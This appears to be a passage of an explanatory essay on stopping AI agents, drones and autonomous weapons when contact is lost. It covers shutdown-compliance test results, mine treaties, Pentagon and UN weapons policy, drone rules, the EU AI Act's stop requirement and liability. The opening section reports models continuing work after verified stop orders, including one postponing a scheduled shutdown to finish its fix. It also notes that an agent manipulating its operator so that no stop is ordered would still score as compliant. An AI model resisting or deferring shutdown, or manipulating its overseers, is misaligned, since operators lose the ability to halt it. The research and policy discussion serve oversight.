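Without signatures, a model that readily obeys real orders may also obey fake ones. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders, while Qwen ignored them all but also ignored many real ones. A signature can distinguish real orders from fake ones only if something checks it. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for a check in only 7% of the signed Terminal-Bench tests and usually stopped anyway. As with Ash, it is safer for ordinary software to check the signature.

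The wording of a signed order also affected how often models failed to comply:

| Order | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain "stop now, please" | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Emergency halt from a human overseer | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Production system is down | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.4% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Task cancelled | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 95% of the token budget used | 1.5% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

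Models complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled, perhaps because there was nothing left to finish. The budget warning sometimes backfired, as when Kimi responded that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Operators may therefore get better compliance by saying that the work is no longer wanted than by mentioning a shortage of time or money.

Some models carried on even after the harness confirmed that the order was genuine, which accounted for 61% of the non-compliant answers on SWE-chat. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its completed fix was "unsubmitted". Other cases look more like confusion than resistance. In nearly half of the non-compliant answers to the plain stop order on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order in words but chose DEFER. On SWE-bench, about half of all non-compliant answers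 gave no reason, and the reasons given in the others may not be what drove the models' behaviour.

Small failure rates matter in a large group. GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on 99.7% of signed Terminal-Bench orders. If failures were independent, 20 such agents would all stop about 94% of the time, but 1,000 would all stop only about 5% of the time. Real failures may not be independent, since agents that run the same model and receive the same order may make the same mistake. Biyani and colleagues tested one agent at a time, so their results don't show whether agents would copy a teammate's refusal the way agents copied cheating in Vaid's experiments.

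The tests also measured only what a model wrote in response to an order. The harness blocked further task commands, and a TERMINATE answer doesn't show that every process ended. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a stop would score as fully compliant. An operator who controls the harness should rely on the agent's cooperation only for cleanup. The harness can give the agent a minute to list and close its sub-agents and scheduled jobs. It should then compare the list with its own records and stop calling the model, whatever the agent has answered.

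## What do law and military policy require when contact is lost?

An operator who can't reach an agent depends on whatever its makers built into it, and the law can require them to build in an automatic shutdown. States first imposed this kind of requirement on sea mines, which stay active after the crew that laid them has left.

### Mines that have to disarm themselves

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings. Neither rule requires the mine to receive a signal. Control over a drifting mine normally ends when the crew releases it, so the mine can be built with a one-hour timer that starts at release, much as a lease runs from its time of issue.

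The convention left large gaps. It covers only contact mines, so the magnetic mines of the Second World War were not covered. It sets no fixed limit on how long a moored mine may stay active, although the parties promised to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. States without suitable mechanisms only had to convert their mines "as soon as possible". Drifting mines remain a danger more than a century later. In September 2022, one exploded against a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea and damaged it.

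In 1996, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set numerical limits on how many anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may remain active. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days. If 10% survive the first mechanism, the backup can therefore fail in no more than 1% of those.

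The same arithmetic applies to the 20 search robots. If each robot's lease timer had a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 would stop on time would be only about 12%. With a 0.1% failure rate, it would be about 98%. A robot's battery can serve as a backup, provided the robot can't recharge by itself.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines do not need these mechanisms if they are in a marked, fenced area that military personnel monitor. The protocol thus allows either continued human supervision or a mechanism that ends the danger automatically.

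Self-destructing mines have a mixed record in the field. After the 1991 Gulf War, before these limits existed, clearance workers in Kuwait found well over a thousand American mines that should have destroyed themselves. Many may have had dead batteries, but they couldn't tell a dead mine from a live one by looking at it, just as an operator can't tell whether a silent robot has stopped. More than 150 states later joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they have a timer. Neither Hague VIII nor Amended Protocol II set up inspections to check that the mechanisms work.

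### What the Pentagon asks of a weapon without a link

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could still finish an attack on a target the operator had chosen, but it could not select a new one.

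Weapons designed to be autonomous were outside that clause. Most needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Separately, weapons had to complete an engagement within a time that matched the commander's intentions, or else end it or request operator input. The 2023 revision added a geographic area and other operational constraints to the time limit. A weapon that has lost its link can't request input, so it must end the engagement once it reaches one of these limits. This works much like a lease, except that the directive lets the commander set the length.

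The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, but the government had not published an update by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a *Washington Post* investigation. Any department can also rewrite its own directive without asking other states, which is one reason many governments want a treaty.

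### The draft rules at the United Nations

CCW member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), their expert group's working draft, listed measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over such weapons. Several apply after contact ends. States should limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. States should also ensure that it can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

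The "and/or" in that measure would let a state meet it with a remote off-switch alone, which would stop working as soon as an enemy jammed the link. The limit on duration would still hold only if the weapon itself enforced it. A rule written for lost contact would require the onboard mechanism in every case and treat the remote switch as an addition.

The group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a report that was "significantly watered down", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays the *Washington Post*, reports that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. According to 谭, the two countries also removed requirements that the weapons operate in a "predictable"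 and "reliable" way. Each country brought about ten lawyers to the final day's drafting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

Losing predictability would weaken control most when a weapon is out of contact. An operator may be able to correct unexpected behavior over a working link, but without one must rely on the forecast made before launch.

### The November 2026 review conference

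The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide their next step. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

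Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night of negotiations. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". By 2:00 a.m. the text was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were removed by 3:30 a.m. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

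The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. That may be right, since two more years of drafting will not remove the veto. A treaty made elsewhere could move faster, but it would bind only the states that joined, and those that opposed a treaty here seem unlikely to join.

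### Should a weapon need a live link to a person?

The argument for a mandatory link is that a person can check the target at the last moment, notice if civilians have arrived and cancel the attack. Investigators can also ask that person afterwards what they saw.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack by a Russian drone that operators had programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region. Forensic analysis showed that the drone was steering itself with a commercial Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when jamming cuts off a drone behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected or targeted, even after the strike.

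Armies facing heavy jamming have a strong argument against a law that would let a weapon attack only while it had a link, because an enemy could then disable the weapon with a transmitter. A disabled drone would have to come down somewhere, possibly in a street nobody had targeted. Homing missiles have also finished attacks without further instructions for decades, and the laws of war apply to them. Türkiye took a similar view at the September talks. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said that references to human control "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

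Many supporters of a treaty don't ask for constant control either. The measures in the working draft would let a weapon operate alone within limits that people have set. So the practical disagreement is over how much people must decide before launch, and whether anyone can enforce the limits they set.

Permission to attack given before launch becomes less reliable as time passes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 9 to 15 minutes to cross a jammed belt 15 to 25 kilometres deep. A fuel tank will still be there when the drone arrives, but people may have taken shelter beside it. Advance permission is therefore safer for attacking a warship in open sea than a petrol station in a town, even with the same drone and software.

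An area limit has a similar weakness. In a test near Bakhmut about two years before Castellanos-Jankiewicz wrote, ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". With such a weapon, the only human judgement is about who is inside the area and whether anyone else can enter it.

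The Pentagon's 2012 clause is a middle course, under which a weapon that loses its link can't choose new targets but can finish an attack. The clause would probably not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, because operators had set the fuel tanks as the target before launch and the drone seems to have hit a building on the way. A rule requiring a drone to abandon its attack when it can't follow its planned path might have helped, if the drone's sensors could detect the problem in time. A live link might also have helped, although pilots crash drones into buildings too.

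### Drones flown out of sight

Civil aviation law requires operators to prepare for lost control links. Under Part 107, the main US rules for small drones, the pilot must check the control links before take-off and ensure that the aircraft "will pose no undue hazard" to other people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Part 107 also requires drones to stay within sight by default. To fly farther, an operator has had to get a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration by showing that the flight would be safe. In August 2025 the agency proposed standing rules for routine flights beyond sight, which would reduce the need for individual waivers.

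The European Union puts more of the duty on the manufacturer. In several of its drone classes, the aircraft must have "a reliable and predictable method" of recovering a lost data link or ending the flight in a way that reduces the effect on others. For one standard type of flight beyond the pilot's sight, the drone must follow a programmed route while the pilot can't see it. The pilot must also be able to force it down independently of the automatic flight controls. This protects against faulty flight software, but it doesn't replace the automatic lost-link procedure, because the command still has to reach the drone.

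The American rule requires a result and lets the pilot choose the method, while the European rule specifies what the machine must be able to do. The European rule is easier to check in advance for a machine that loses contact, because an inspector can cut the link on a test flight and watch what happens.

Both were written for one aircraft and its pilot. Testing a single drone's return flight would not have revealed the risk of collisions in sending the whole Melbourne swarm home. Rules for groups of agents need a test in which many agents lose contact at the same time.

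### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to be able to intervene in it or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

A button at the operator's post would not serve this rule's purpose if most of the robots couldn't receive its signal. A lease might qualify as a "similar procedure", because the operator can interrupt the robots by not renewing it. But the article sets no time limit, so someone could argue that a two-hour lease is enough in a flooded town and that a ten-second one is necessary beside a factory worker. Regulators could settle this by requiring makers to state the longest the system could take to stop, with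 and without a link, and to justify that delay given the harm the system could do in that time.

### How thin the law of stopping is

Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may resume.

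The omission of rules for resuming matters more than it may seem. After Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, access returned in stages, once the company had trained a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. The sequence was sensible, but Anthropic and the government had to work it out during the event. In the flooded town, an operator who halted the search because of rescue boats would need to know what evidence is enough to restart it.

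Perez's other evidence is the finding that about 80% of AI incidents involved no stop. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, under a protocol fixed in advance. The fixed protocol keeps the researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the result, and disagreements between the models can reveal unclear cases. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two human experts with different backgrounds.

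The 80% also doesn't measure how often attempts to stop AI succeed, because people report incidents mainly when something has gone wrong, and a fault stopped in the first minute may never enter a database. It is more useful for asking what was missing in known failures. People mostly lacked legal or institutional authority in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, and the technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents.

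That second finding applies closely to lost contact, because a court order can't reach a robot in a cellar any sooner than its operator can. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every site where someone can do so, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. A second layer of measures would limit the harm when a stop fails.

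These powers could matter a great deal for software agents in data centres. When a robot or weapon is out of contact, the relevant site is the machine itself, so the duty would have to apply before the machine is deployed. An authority could refuse to approve any machine without a working timer. The mine treaties tried to impose a similar requirement, but without an inspector.

### Who pays when a stop fails, or should not have happened

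Perez argues that the law must assign responsibility for a stop that fails, comes too late or should never have been made. Liability law already covers some of these cases. Suppose one of the search robots keeps working too long and injures someone. If a defective timer failed to stop it when its lease expired, the injured person may have a claim against the manufacturer. If the timer worked but the operator had set a 12-hour lease for no good reason, the operator is the more likely defendant.

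The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant proves that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. If courts treat the AI Act's stop requirement as such a rule, a missing or broken stop function could shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

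A wrongful stop is harder to challenge in court. If someone halts all 20 robots by mistake and a trapped person dies, the family would have to show that a robot would probably have found the person in time, which may be impossible because the search had no certain outcome. An operator who thinks only about lawsuits would therefore stop the robots too readily. In other settings the incentive is to keep running, for instance when a company would lose money from every hour of downtime while strangers bear the harm from carrying on. Lawmakers could protect people who order a stop in good faith but keep liability for reckless or malicious stops.

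Governments can also stop AI systems wrongfully. According to Perez, the government did not publish its order against Anthropic's models or state the legal basis for it. Anthropic disputed that the risk justified the order. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. Without published reasons, courts and customers have little to review.

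In war, the difficulty is connecting a death to a person's decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that international criminal law requires intent, and that a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted for launching a weapon that kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The operators in Zaporizhzhia, for example, targeted fuel tanks and did not choose the people who died. This is a serious gap in individual criminal liability, but a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The GGE on LAWS draft would also have states investigate incidents that may break the laws of war. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them.

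All of these claims depend on records that survive the loss of contact. If the post's log shows that the last renewal expired at 3:00 and the robot's log shows that it forced a door at 3:20, the timer failed. If the renewal ran until 4:00, the robot's permission was still valid, and a court would instead examine why the operator had granted it for so long.
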